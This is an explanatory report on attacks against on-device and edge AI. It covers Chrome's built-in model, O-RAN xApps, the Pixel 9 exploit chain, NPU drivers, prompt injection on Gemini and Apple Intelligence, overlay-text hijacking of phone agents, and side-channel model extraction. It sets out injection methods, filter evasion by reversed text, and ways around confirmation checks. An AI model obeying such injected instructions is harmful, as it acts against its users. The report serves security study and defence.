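Chrome also installs a 4.27 GB language model on suitable desktop computers without asking, according to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*. Any website that uses HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites now use, can run the model without any change to the settings. Chrome doesn't ask the user for consent, show that the model is in use or limit how often a site can run it. The HTTPS requirement does little to stop attackers, since malicious sites can use HTTPS too.

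In April 2026, Bogadi announced in *Intent to Ship* (2026) that Google would open its Gemini Nano model to websites in Chrome 148 through an interface called the Prompt API. Browser extensions already had access. The first release was for desktop computers and Chromebooks, with an Android version to follow.

MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, states that the user must also have interacted with the page recently, for example by clicking on it, before a site can start a session with the model. Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, tested later versions of Chrome and found that this requirement applied only until the browser had downloaded the model. After that, a page could start a session without a click.

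A website that runs the model can have it process text, pictures or sound that the page supplies, but this doesn't give the site a foothold on the computer or access to the visitor's files or other tabs. The site can use up processing power and battery. Fleshman and Lucas also cite research showing that the model's availability and speed can reveal what class of hardware a visitor has. TrendAI's complaint is therefore mainly about consent.

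Assistants with wider permissions are more dangerous because an attacker who controls one can use those permissions. Fleshman and Lucas describe a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel that let an extension with only basic permissions take over the panel and use its access to the camera, microphone, screenshots and local files. A stranger who reaches an exposed assistant can similarly use its tools.

After a researcher objected to Chrome's silent download of the built-in model, Google told Engadget (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*) that the model supports scam detection and developer tools without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it if the computer runs low on resources. Bogadi adds that one shared model saves users from downloading a different one for every site. These are real advantages, but they are not reasons to let a site use the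 model without asking the user first.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, took a negative position on Google's interface, and MDN lists two browser vendors as opposed. Opera, however, announced a similar feature in October 2026. *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the preview version asks users for permission site by site.

Users can turn off Chrome's on-device AI in the browser's settings, according to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026). Companies can block websites' access to the model or remove it from all their computers, but they then lose the features that depend on it.

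Fleshman and Lucas mainly studied what an intruder could do with the model after getting into a computer some other way. They wrote a small program that used the model to sort through a victim's files. In a test on source code, it flagged 93% of the files that contained passwords or keys, but also flagged many that didn't. In a simulated operation, the model had to read a password from a picture, open a locked archive and copy the file that held a secret key. It succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts (82%) with a step-by-step plan, and in 60% when given only a general goal.

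The built-in model helps an intruder stay hidden because it needs no account and works offline. Malware that uses a cloud model needs an account that the provider can close, and it produces network traffic that a company can notice. Fleshman and Lucas told Google that a program already on the computer could get around the click requirement, but Google marked the report "Won't Fix". This fits Chrome's general policy of not trying to protect users from code that already runs with their permissions. The policy is reasonable for a browser, because such code can read the files anyway, but it leaves companies to detect this use of the model themselves.

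### AI that runs the mobile network

Mobile operators have begun to use machine learning to manage the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. O-RAN is a set of open standards that lets operators combine equipment and software from different suppliers in this part of the network. Its controllers run small apps, much as a phone runs apps from different developers. xApps handle decisions that take less than about a second, and rApps handle slower ones.

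The apps share data about the network. One app may collect signal measurements and store them in a database, and another may run a model on them to detect interference. A malicious app with permission to change the database can alter the measurements before the second app reads them. The second app then makes the wrong decision, even though its code and model are unchanged.

The malicious app can change the model's input directly, so this adversarial example avoids the usual delivery problem. The app only has to alter the data in time for the model to use it.

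In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN based Cellular Networks* (2024), Chiejina and colleagues built a small mobile network with real radio signals and wrote a malicious xApp to attack another xApp that classified interference. They tested two versions of the victim, one that read spectrograms (pictures of signal strength across time and frequency) and one that read performance figures from the network. The attack reduced accuracy by up to 100% for the first and up to 96.3% for the second, and the network's performance fell as a result.

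They also tested a defence called distillation, which trains a second model to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of only its final answers. This tends to make the second model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The protected model was up to 98.3% accurate under attack, better than with ordinary adversarial training.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) tested a malicious app that had only black-box access to the victim's model, so the attack was prepared on an imitation of that model. The researchers also saved time by calculating single changes that worked on many different inputs, instead of a new change for each measurement. They tested the attack on an xApp that classified interference and an rApp that saved power, and it still worked against several well-known defences. The good results for distillation in 2024 may therefore not hold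 against other attacks.

In these experiments, the researchers put the malicious app on the controller themselves. A real attacker would have to get the operator to install it or break into the company that supplies a trusted app, so this route is more like a supply chain compromise than connecting to an open server. Operators can check who made an app before installing it and restrict which data each app may change, so that an app that only needs to read signal measurements can't rewrite them.

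## How do a phone's AI features expose it to incoming messages and on-screen text?

AI features on a phone often process messages before the user has opened them, or read text that the user never notices. An attacker can run code on the phone by exploiting a bug in the ordinary software that prepares a message for the model. An attacker can also write text that an assistant treats as an instruction. This doesn't usually let them run code, but it lets them misuse the assistant's permissions.

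Anyone who knows a person's phone number or email address can send them an attack as a message, so these attacks avoid the delivery problem that limits attacks with copied models.

### The voice message attack on the Pixel 9

Google Messages, a texting app on many Android phones, can turn voice messages into text. It decodes audio attachments as they arrive, before the user opens the message. In January 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that searches for serious software flaws, published a zero-click attack on the Pixel 9 that used this feature to take full control of the phone, starting from a text message.

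An audio decoder turns a compressed file back into sound. The transcription feature could use every audio decoder on the phone, including the Dolby Unified Decoder, which most Android manufacturers build into their devices. People rarely send each other Dolby files, because the formats are mainly for films and television and Android phones have no software for creating them. But an attacker could send one to reach the Dolby decoder.

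The flaw in that decoder was an integer overflow, the same kind of mistake that affected llama.cpp. An audio file can declare the size of a block of extra data, and the decoder rounded this size up to a multiple of eight. If the size was close to the largest possible number, rounding made it wrap around to a small one, so the decoder reserved too little memory. It then copied the data until the supplied data ran out, which let the attacker control how much memory to overwrite.

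The attack needed no action from the victim, but it had to guess part of a memory address, which could be any one of 16 possible values. A wrong guess crashed the decoder, but it restarted after about three seconds and the attacker could send the message again. Project Zero gives an average of 24 seconds until the attack succeeds. If the value changes randomly at each restart, the average should be 15 failures, or about 45 seconds, which is still quick.

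Android runs its media decoders in a sandbox, so the attacker needed another flaw to reach the rest of the phone. Project Zero (2026) found one in the driver for BigWave, a part of the Pixel 9's chip that speeds up AV1 video decoding. Video decoders need this hardware, so the sandbox allows access to its driver. The Dolby decoder only handles sound, but it ran under the same rules and could also reach the driver.

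The BigWave flaw was a use-after-free, like the one in llama.cpp's Android binding. A program sends the driver a job and waits up to 16 seconds for the result. If the queue is long, the driver may start the job just as the program stops waiting. If the program then closes its connection, the driver frees the job's memory too early. An attacker who puts their own data in that memory can make the driver overwrite parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system. In the demonstration, the attack took a picture with the phone's camera and sent it over the internet.

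The AI feature contributed to the attack by automatically running a rarely needed decoder on files from strangers. Neither flaw was in an AI model. The attacker's code ran while the phone was decoding the audio, so it didn't matter how the transcription model worked or whether it ran on the phone or on a server, and BigWave processes video rather than neural networks. Project Zero recommends removing uncommon decoders from such automatic processing, which would leave transcription working for the formats people normally send.

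### The effort, the patches and Apple's protection

Project Zero found the flaw in the Dolby decoder in less than two days and the one in the BigWave driver in less than one. This followed about three weeks of preparation for the decoder and four weeks of building a tool to analyse drivers. Writing working exploits took eight person-weeks for the decoder and three for the driver. Attackers would need specialist skills, but a well-funded group could do that amount of work.

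Two standard protections were missing or ineffective, which made the team's work faster. The Pixel 9 did not limit which kernel functions the Dolby decoder could call, although Android's public code includes such a limit. Project Zero estimates that this limit would have added at least a person-month of work. Android also loads the kernel at an unpredictable address, but a problem known since 2016 made this ineffective on Pixels and saved the team about six weeks.

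The patches took longer than the attack. Project Zero reported the decoder flaw to Dolby on 26 June 2025. Samsung released the first patch for any Android phone 139 days later, on 12 November, and Pixel owners waited another 54 days, until 5 January 2026. By then the flaw had been public for 82 days.

The delay came partly from judging each flaw separately. Android rated the decoder flaw "Moderate" because the decoder runs in a sandbox. The BigWave flaw was also rated "Moderate" at first, because an attacker would already need a privileged position to use it. Each rating relied on the other barrier to stop an attacker, but both barriers were flawed. Samsung rated the same decoder flaw "Critical", and Android has since changed its rules to give future flaws of this type that rating too.

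Apple devices also contain the Dolby decoder and its programming mistake, but Project Zero could not exploit the flaw on an iPhone or a Mac. Apple's version prevents the attack with automatic checks that stop the decoder from writing outside the memory it has reserved.

Newer Apple devices also have Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which uses hardware to help detect improper use of memory. Project Zero judged that MIE alone would not have stopped the decoder attack, because the decoder manages part of its memory itself, but that it would have made a kernel flaw like BigWave's harder to exploit. In May 2026, the security company Calif announced a macOS kernel exploit that works on Apple's M5 chip despite MIE. Pixels from the Pixel 8 onwards have a similar hardware feature, but it is off unless the user turns on Advanced Protection mode.

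### The Pixel 10

Project Zero (2026) later built a similar attack for the Pixel 10. Adapting the decoder exploit mostly meant updating memory addresses. The BigWave exploit couldn't be reused because the Pixel 10 has a different video chip instead of BigWave, with a new driver from the same developers.

Two researchers found a serious flaw in this driver after two hours, and writing the full exploit took less than a day. The driver lets a program access the video chip's controls as if they were part of the program's own memory. It did not check the size of the area a program requested, so a program could request an area that also included the kernel, then read or change the kernel.

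The researchers reported the flaw on 24 November 2025. This time Android rated it "High", and the patch arrived 71 days later, in February 2026. The January update had already fixed the Dolby decoder, so the complete attack worked only on phones last updated in December 2025 or earlier.

Android had therefore become faster at fixing driver flaws, but the drivers had not clearly improved. Project Zero had hoped that the BigWave reports would lead the developers to check their other drivers. Five months later, a brief review turned up a flaw that was even easier to exploit.

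### Drivers for AI accelerators

Drivers for AI accelerators, which phone makers often call neural processing units (NPUs), have similar weaknesses. To use an accelerator, an app passes its model and data to the driver, which reserves memory, tracks running jobs and sends the work to the chip. The driver is part of the kernel, so a flaw in it can expose the whole phone.

On some phones, ordinary apps can reach the NPU driver directly, so a malicious app would not have to take over a media decoder first. *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor*, a CODE BLUE conference presentation, shows that Samsung's access rules let apps open both the NPU and graphics drivers on phones with its Exynos chips. The researchers found 13 flaws in Exynos software in a month, ten of them in the NPU. They had picked Exynos partly because few people had studied it and Samsung was still adding code, so other drivers may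 have fewer flaws.

Blocking apps from these drivers would be safer, but apps that include their own models would lose direct access to the fast hardware. A system service can stand between the app and the driver. Wu's *Apple Neural Engine Internal* describes how a request to Apple's accelerator goes from the app through a background service to the kernel driver and then to the chip's firmware. Even with this service, a flaw described in Rapid7's *OS X update for Apple Neural Engine (CVE-2024-27826)* (2024) could let an app run code with kernel privileges until Apple fixed it in iOS 17.5 and the matching macOS updates.

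Samsung's NPU driver contained some basic mistakes. In 2020, Ben Hawkes of Project Zero reported several flaws caused by what Azad (2020), who wrote an exploit for the driver, calls a complete lack of input checks. Samsung released a patch that November. TASZK Security Labs' *[BugTales] Da Vinci Hits a Nerve* describes how a researcher independently found the same flaws and was still working on an exploit when Hawkes reported them. If two people found the flaws separately, attackers probably could too. According to SentinelOne, attackers have exploited at least one flaw in this driver.

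Missing checks were still a problem five years later. STAR Labs' *(CVE-2025-23107) Samsung Exynos NPU Driver Out-of-Bounds Write via Undersized User Buffer* describes a Galaxy S24+ driver that didn't properly check memory areas supplied by an app and could write past the end of one. The phone uses its NPU for camera processing, live translation and photo editing. The problem extends beyond Samsung and Apple. The TASZK researcher went on to exploit Huawei's NPU driver, and GitHub's *Fall of the machines* describes an exploit for Qualcomm's.

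These drivers are hard to secure, partly because a new chip often needs new code, as the Pixel 10 did. The driver also has to accept complicated data from untrusted apps, and its jobs run at the same time as the apps that submitted them, which allows timing mistakes like the one in BigWave. Fixes can also take a long time to reach users. One of the BigWave flaws that Project Zero found in June 2025 had been known since February 2024, although the fix only required swapping two lines of code.

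Project Zero calls drivers a "soft target" on Android, and Google's threat analysts have counted 16 Android driver flaws that attackers have used since 2023. Project Zero recommends using safer programming languages such as Rust, reviewing the security of new drivers, letting fewer programs access drivers, and creating a faster way to update them.

AI tools may make the remaining flaws easier to find. *Any Android App Can Shut Down the Phone* (Martin, September 2026) reports that an AI tool from Martin's company, Xint, found a flaw in a Pixel graphics driver in three hours, using the compiled driver without its source code. Any app could use the flaw to switch off the phone without special permissions. A colleague of Martin's thinks an attacker might also be able to read kernel memory or gain higher privileges, but Xint had demonstrated only the crash. Xint sells the tool, so its account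 is partly advertising, though Project Zero's researchers found their driver flaws just as quickly. Google had no fix ready when Martin published because Xint had reported the flaw only that morning.

To exploit a driver flaw, an attacker normally needs initial access to the phone first, either through a malicious app or by taking over a program that handles incoming data, such as the Dolby decoder.

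### How a message becomes an instruction

Prompt injection can work without a memory error because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any material the assistant has looked up as one sequence of text. The software can label each part, but the model may still follow an instruction in the wrong part.

Suppose a user asks an assistant what is on their calendar. The assistant retrieves the day's events, including a stranger's invitation with an instruction in its title. If the model follows that instruction, the assistant may do something the user never asked for.

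In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks of this kind on Google's Gemini assistants, which include a website, a phone app and Google Assistant. They placed instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacks could delete calendar events, extract emails, start a video call that showed the user, and, in a home with connected appliances, open the windows or switch on the boiler.

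The Gemini models in these assistants run in Google's data centres, but an attack can still affect the phone because the assistant can open other apps. For example, an instruction in an invitation can make it open Zoom.

The attacks started only when the user asked about their emails, events or files, so they were not zero-click. For some actions, the user also had to reply. Google's software stopped an injected instruction from immediately starting an unrelated tool, so the researchers told the model to wait until the user next said something ordinary such as "thanks".

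Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. This figure is not a success rate. It combines the possible harm with an average of six scores for how easy the attack is to carry out. For example, an attack might need only a laptop (3 points), no expertise (3), less than a day's preparation (3), the victim's email address (2) and a common request from the user (2), and be possible at any time (3). Its average is

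(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 6 ≈ 2.67,

which counts as "very likely" on the researchers' scale. If it opened a window, they would class the harm as severe and the overall risk as very high. None of the six scores measures how often the model follows the injected instruction.

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google responded by asking users for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and using classifiers designed to detect injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

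### Instructions in notifications

Yair's company, SafeBreach, reported a way around these defences less than two months after Google described them in a statement for the study. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes attacks on Gemini's voice assistant through Android notifications. An assistant that reads notifications aloud also processes text from strangers, which can come from any app that shows messages, including WhatsApp, Slack and SMS.

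An attacker can do harm just by changing what the assistant says. An injected instruction could make it announce a fake message as if it came from one of the user's contacts. The attacker doesn't need to know any names, because the instruction could tell the model to use the name of another sender in the notifications. A driver who can't look at the phone would have no easy way to notice that the message is fake.

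Starting other tools was harder. Gemini refused every time SafeBreach tried the earlier method of waiting for a word such as "thanks". But it opened a window if it had first asked whether to and the user had said yes. The researcher concluded that Google's check compared the user's reply with the assistant's last question.

The new attack made the assistant ask for permission in a way the user wouldn't understand. The assistant could ask in a foreign language and then add a harmless question in English. It could also put the permission request in the text of a link, which appeared on the screen but which the voice assistant did not read aloud. When the user answered "yes" to the harmless question, the software treated that as permission for the attacker's action.

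SafeBreach used this method to open windows, save false information in the assistant's long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a message to a phone could also affect the assistant on a computer or smart speaker. SafeBreach published demonstrations of these attacks but did not publish a success rate for the new method.

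SafeBreach reported the attacks on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that improved classifiers stopped them. Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that the fix was on Google's servers and that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attacks on real victims.

### Apple's on-device model

Apple Intelligence has a small language model that runs on the device and a larger one in a private cloud. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes an attack on the small model. App developers can use this model through the operating system, for example to summarise web pages or emails. The user's text can then stay on the device, but the model still processes whatever a stranger has put in the page or email.

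As far as RSAC could tell, apps can't read the model's weights, and every request passes through two filters, one that checks the input for unsafe content and one that checks the model's answer. The attack had to make the model follow an injected instruction and get past both filters.

To make the model follow its instructions, RSAC used a "Neural Exec", a seemingly nonsensical string, generated by an optimisation program, that is effective at making a model follow the words placed inside it. Attackers can reuse the string with different instructions. To get past the filters, the researchers wrote the forbidden words backwards and added an invisible character that displays text from right to left, so the user saw normal words even though the filters processed reversed text.

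In 76 of 100 random tests, the attack made the model produce an offensive or harmful text chosen by the researchers. The tests combined different app instructions, Wikipedia paragraphs and target texts.

RSAC's account for a general audience, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, suggests more serious consequences, such as an attacker might be able to access health data or family videos through apps that use the model. The test did not involve stealing data from an app. An attacker could reach only the data or functions that the developer had connected to the model, and might also face the app's own protections.

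RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than a million people used apps that could be vulnerable. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of users write one. That assumption alone makes the highest estimate ten times the lowest. RSAC had seen no real attacks.

Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, 160 days after RSAC's report. Google had taken 89 days to confirm its fix for the notification attacks. Google could protect everyone by changing its servers, while Apple's customers had to install an update, but two cases are too few to show that cloud models always get faster fixes.

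### Text that only the agent can see

Some AI agents operate a phone by taking a screenshot, sending it to a model that can interpret images, and carrying out the action the model returns, such as tapping a button. They repeat this until the task is finished.

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on five open-source Android agents. In all five, the agent program runs on a computer connected to the phone and sends screenshots to a model that doesn't run on the phone either. The user also has to enable USB debugging, a developer feature that lets the computer control the phone.

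The attacker's starting point is a malicious app on the same phone. With permission to draw over other apps, it can cover the screen with an almost transparent layer of text. If the text has opacity α, the colour value of each pixel under a letter becomes

α × text value + (1 − α) × background value.

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 255, black text at 3% opacity on a white background has a pixel value of about 247 (0.97 × 255), only eight steps darker than the background. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that people normally can't detect text below about 5% opacity, but the pixel values in the screenshot still differ, and the model can use that difference.

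The researchers showed each of six models the harmless phrase "This is a line of text" 20 times at each opacity level. At 2% opacity, the models read it in 117 of 120 attempts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V never missed it, while Qwen3-VL-Plus missed it once and AutoGLM-Phone twice. At 8% and above, all six models read it every time. The test showed that models can read nearly invisible text, but it did not measure how often they would follow an instruction written that way.

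The app can also hide text in the corners of the display. A screenshot is a full rectangle, but many phone screens have rounded corners. If the corner has radius R, the hidden strip at a distance y from the top has a width of

R − √(R² − (R − y)²).

The Pixel 4's rounded screen corners have a radius of 132 pixels. Twelve pixels from the top, a corner hides a strip about 77 pixels wide, enough for a short command in small letters. All five agents recognised commands placed there.

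The study also tested attacks on the connections between the phone, the agent and the computer:

| Attack | What the malicious app needs | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly transparent text | Permission to draw over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| Text in hidden corners | Permission to draw over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| False login screen | Accessibility access | 5 of 5 |
| Altered screenshot file | Access to shared storage | 4 of 5 |
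| Intercepting text sent openly between apps | No permission | 3 of 5 |
| Reading text as the agent types it | Accessibility access | 5 of 5 |
| Running a command on the computer | Depends on how the attacker inserts the text | 4 of 5 |

The altered screenshots worked in 19 or 20 of 20 attempts, and the other attacks on these connections succeeded every time against the agents they affected. Some of these attacks would be dangerous even without an AI agent. For example, an app with accessibility access, which Android provides for tools such as screen readers, can read what people type, too. But a false login screen may deceive an agent more easily than a person, who might notice something wrong and stop.

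In the most serious demonstration, Zhang and colleagues combined several attacks to get from the phone to the computer. A user asked the agent to send a message. Faint text on the screen contained an instruction to wait before taking another screenshot, which gave the malicious app time to alter the saved image. The altered image contained an instruction to type text that included a computer command. The agent's software passed this text to the computer's command line without making it safe, and the computer ran the command.

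According to the paper's introduction, such an attack needs only permission to access shared storage, but the version the paper demonstrates also needed permission to draw over other apps. An app with these two fairly common permissions could still take control of a computer that it had no direct access to.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do without a malicious app by hiding instructions in the colours of a picture and sending the picture through a messaging service. The agent would read the picture when it appeared on the screen. In their experiment, they changed the saved image directly on the phone. Messaging services often compress pictures and discard some colour detail, which might destroy the hidden text.

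Two other studies found weaknesses in phone agents. *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (2025) tested eight agents, including some that read text instead of screenshots. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) tested agents in a changing phone environment where an attacker could manipulate what appeared on the screen. The weaknesses therefore extend beyond the five agents that Zhang and colleagues studied. But assistants that manufacturers build into their phones have different permissions, so they need separate tests.

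### Fixes for phone agents

Several problems with phone agents have simple fixes. An agent can send screenshots straight to the computer instead of saving them where other apps can change them. MobA, one of the five agents, already did this and avoided the screenshot attack. Open-AutoGLM encoded text before sending it to the command line, which blocked the attack on the computer. Increasing a screenshot's contrast may expose faint text, though it won't catch every hidden instruction.

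The projects had no private channel for security reports, so Zhang and colleagues had trouble reporting the flaws and used public contacts and outside reporting services instead. Their paper doesn't record any fixes by the developers.

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions can also help, but only if the user sees what they are approving. SafeBreach got around Google's check by hiding the real question. A screen-reading agent may skip the confirmation entirely if false text on the screen makes a dangerous action look routine. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the action itself to decide whether confirmation is needed. For example, ordinary program code could require confirmation for every payment and show the amount and recipient in a prompt the model does not write.

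## What does physical possession of the device add?

An attacker who holds a device can measure its chips while the model runs, or disturb them at a chosen moment. Measurements can reveal a model's structure, and sometimes its weights, even if the attacker can't read the model file or memory. Disturbing a chip (fault injection) can make the device skip a security check and expose everything stored on it.

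Researchers have recovered the structure of models on Google's Edge TPU almost without error. On Nvidia's small graphics chips, they have recovered only a few thousand of a model's millions of weights. They did most of this work on development boards in laboratories. An attacker needs to take measurements from the device only if they can't copy the model from the app package or from memory.

### Why edge hardware is more exposed than a server

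*Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, points out that physical access to edge devices allows attacks that aren't feasible in a data centre. An attacker can buy a camera or a development board, remove its cooling parts and measure it for months. They can also buy another identical device and load it with models whose weights they know, to learn which signals those weights produce.

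Developers can do little about this once they have sold the device. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two Nvidia boards and reported this to Nvidia, which acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. That advice is sensible for a factory that can lock its equipment away, but it doesn't help a company that sells a device and wants to keep the model on it secret from buyers.

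### How measurements reveal a model's structure

A chip's power draw varies as it works, and the changing currents give off electromagnetic radiation that a probe can pick up. A recording of either the power draw or the radiation over time is called a trace.

An attacker might want to know the size of the grid of weights that a convolution slides across a picture. At each position, a 3 by 3 grid needs 9 multiplications and a 5 by 5 grid needs 25. On a chip that multiplies at a constant rate, the convolution's part of the trace would therefore be about 2.8 times as long for the larger grid, all else being equal.

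Length alone can be ambiguous. A layer with 25 grids of 3 by 3 and one with 9 grids of 5 by 5 both do 225 multiplications per position, so attackers also look at the shape of the trace. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks, convolutions produce repeated patterns with characteristic peaks, while a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produces sharp spikes. In simple models, an attacker can count the layers by counting the repetitions. This is harder on chips that do many calculations at once.

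### Recovering the structure of models on Google's Edge TPU

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic traces to recover models from the Edge TPU, Google's accelerator for small devices. They took the fan and heat sink off a Coral Dev Board, used a motorised probe to find the spot with the strongest signal, and recorded it with an oscilloscope. A separate instrument detected the start of the calculation so the recordings lined up.

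Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design, so the researchers couldn't calculate what signal a particular layer should produce. Instead, they ran possible layers on the board and compared their traces with the unknown model's. They considered 5,528 possibilities for each layer, which differed in type, size and other settings. After finding the best match for the first layer, they kept it fixed and tried all the possibilities for the second.

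Working layer by layer keeps the search manageable. Two layers have 5,528², or about 30.6 million, possible combinations, but finding them one at a time takes only 11,056 comparisons. Each layer took about three hours. At that rate, a model with 28 layers takes three and a half days, and the largest in the study, with 242 layers, takes a month.

The method's accuracy averaged 99.91% over 18 published models, and it made no mistakes on 14 of them. Its mistakes on the other four were small. In one case, it found 963 output values in a layer that had 965.

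But this figure doesn't cover the whole structure. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess correctly which two. They found a way to identify the inputs of layers that add two outputs together, but it requires setting some of the unknown model's weights to zero, and they left open how an attacker would do that on the target device. The method didn't work for layers that join two outputs end to end.

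The attacker must also be able to run their own models on the same hardware. That is easy on a development board, but a finished product may run only the manufacturer's software. Kurian and colleagues note that Google also uses the Edge TPU in Pixel phones, but they tested it only on a development board.

The attack recovers the model's structure but not its weights, so the copy can't answer questions until someone trains it. The structure still helps an attacker train an imitation or work out which public model the developer started from.

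### Recovering weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards

To get the weights, BarraCUDA exploits the way a chip adds up a long sum. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and the chip builds it in steps:

new sum = previous sum + weight × input.

An attacker who knows the input and the previous sum can guess the weight and calculate what the new sum would be. They can test the guess because the radiation depends partly on how many 1s the new sum contains in binary.

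Suppose the previous sum is 0 and the attacker tries the inputs 3 and 5. If the weight is 5, the new sums are 15 and 25, or 1111 and 11001 in binary. The first sum has four 1s and the second has three, so the first signal should be stronger. If the weight is 3, the sums are 9 and 15, or 1001 and 1111. The second sum now has four 1s and the first has only two, so the second signal should be stronger.

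In practice, a single pair of measurements is useless because a graphics chip does many other calculations at the same time. Horvath and colleagues recorded up to millions of runs with different inputs and chose the weight whose predictions best matched the signal. They tested the attack on EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit decimal numbers | 8-bit whole numbers |
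| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Values recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Most traces needed for one value | 20 million | 3 million |

In the first layer, the 8-bit weights were easier to recover than 16-bit weights because each has only 256 possible values, compared with about 35,000 plausible values for a 16-bit weight. In deeper layers, the Orin Nano combines four weights in one step, so the attacker has to guess all four together from 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. An attacker could avoid this by choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero. This worked on a separate network with only one layer, but the researchers hadn't established whether it would work deep inside a real model.

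The attacker can reuse the same recordings for every weight, but the analysis takes about six minutes per 16-bit weight. A model with five million weights would take one computer 57 years if it handled them one at a time, though many computers could share the work. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

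The experiment also assumed that the attacker already knew the model's structure, which TPUXtract recovers on a different chip. The weights in the test were random rather than trained. The method worked on the earliest layers, which developers often leave unchanged when they adapt a public model, so an attacker could spend weeks recovering weights that anyone can download.

### When only the developer's changes are secret

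An attacker may also have less to extract if the base model is public. *Kraken* (2026) considers language models adapted with LoRA, a common type of adapter. The attacker can download the base model and only has to extract the adapter.

A table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights contains about 4.2 million numbers. LoRA can describe the developer's changes to it with two narrow tables, for example 2,048 by 8 and 8 by 2,048, which together contain 32,768 numbers, or 128 times fewer. At BarraCUDA's speed of six minutes per weight, one computer would still need about 137 days to recover them, and a language model has many such tables. Kraken makes the close-range attack more efficient, so these times may fall.

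Kraken also includes a proof of concept for measuring the radiation from hardware running a language model from further away (in the far field). If that became practical, attackers might not have to open the device. But the test used an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that consumes far more power than a phone, so it is weak evidence of how far a phone's signals would carry.

### Phones, caches and timing

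Researchers have tried few of these attacks on phones. Huang and colleagues list only two side-channel studies, one by Liu and Wang that used power measurements and one called DeepCache.

A cache is a small, fast memory that several programs may share. A program can time its own memory accesses to work out what another program has recently used. The attacker needs a program running on the device but doesn't have to open the device itself, so this method suits a malicious app better than a thief.

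According to the comparison in TPUXtract, earlier cache and timing attacks were limited. One recovered much of a model's structure from a Dell desktop, but only when the attacker and victim shared hardware. Another used timing to identify models on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator, and could recognise only models already known to the attacker. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), by the BarraCUDA team, combined timing and electromagnetic signals to tell models apart on a Jetson Nano, but had the same limit.

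Developers often adapt public models, so for many apps an attacker may only need to recognise which public model the developer started from. This gives the attacker most of the model's structure without measuring each layer.

### Recovering what a user shows or tells the model

Some newer attacks target the user's data instead of the model. Pankner and colleagues used electromagnetic signals from the Coral Edge TPU to recover the model's inputs. They note that edge devices often process medical images and biometric data such as faces. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026) describes attacks on language models that recover users' prompts and the model's output.

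These attacks can harm people other than the developer, but they are harder to carry out in secret. An attacker who wants to steal a model can buy a device and measure it at home, but stealing a patient's scan requires a probe close to the device while it processes that scan. A technician who services a shared machine might be able to place one, but a thief usually couldn't use this attack because the owner stops using a stolen device.

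Cache attacks avoid this problem if the attacker can get a program onto the victim's computer. Two papers from 2025, *I Know What You Said* and *Spill the Beans*, used processor caches to leak text from language models. Each token (a word or part of a word) has its own row in a table that the model reads. If a malicious program can detect which row the processor has just loaded, it can work out the token.

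### Fault injection and Tesla's driver-assistance computer

A chip works reliably only within a certain range of voltages. If the voltage drops very briefly, the chip may miscalculate or skip an instruction. Most such errors crash the device. But if the error happens while the device is checking whether its software is genuine, the device may accept software that it should reject. Attackers can rarely predict the right moment exactly, so they restart the device and try again, which they can do as often as they like on their own hardware.

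In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack of this kind on the computer behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. A brief voltage disturbance gave them root access, or full control of the operating system. They could then extract program code and user data, including a secret key the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

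This result is more serious for model theft than a side-channel attack, because someone with full control of the computer can copy the stored files instead of inferring weights one at a time from faint signals. Access to the data also has legitimate uses. Crash investigators, for example, might want recordings from the car's cameras without relying on Tesla for them.

The attack didn't give the researchers control of other people's cars, because it required physical access to the computer and the key they extracted was unique to that unit. However, a person who took apart a stolen or second-hand computer could look for the previous owner's data, and a flaw found in the extracted code might exist in every car with the same software. The hardware attack reported in October 2026 is separate and concerns the host computers that run large AI systems, according to *Hackers could poison AI models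 by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026).

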